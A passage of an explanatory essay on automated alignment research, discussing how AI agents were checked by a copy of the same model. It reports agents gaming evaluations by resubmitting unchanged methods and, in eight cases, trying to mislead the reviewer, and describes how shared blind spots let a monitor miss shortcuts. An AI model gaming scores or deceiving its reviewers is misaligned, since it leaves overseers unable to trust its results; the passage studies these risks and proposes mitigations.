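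The project could make its agents search for more novel methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in a separate audit than the one that won without this requirement, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse.

The checking was not independent either, because Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in eight they had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. But if Opus 4.8 wrongly regarded some shortcut as legitimate, the copy reviewing the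 work would probably make the same mistake as the agent that took the shortcut.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about a similar failure on a larger scale, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research requires judgments that are hard to check, so agents could produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Developers would then use the model with false confidence. Working in teams may not help, since Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

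A merged project that trained one model and used copies of it for most of its safety research would be highly vulnerable to this kind of error. It could reduce the risk by training a second model differently or by keeping the companies' old models as reviewers. Separate developers would have different models from the start, although models from different companies also share many mistakes. Anthropic has published the software for running its agents, so OpenAI or Google could test whether their own models find different solutions to the same ten problems.
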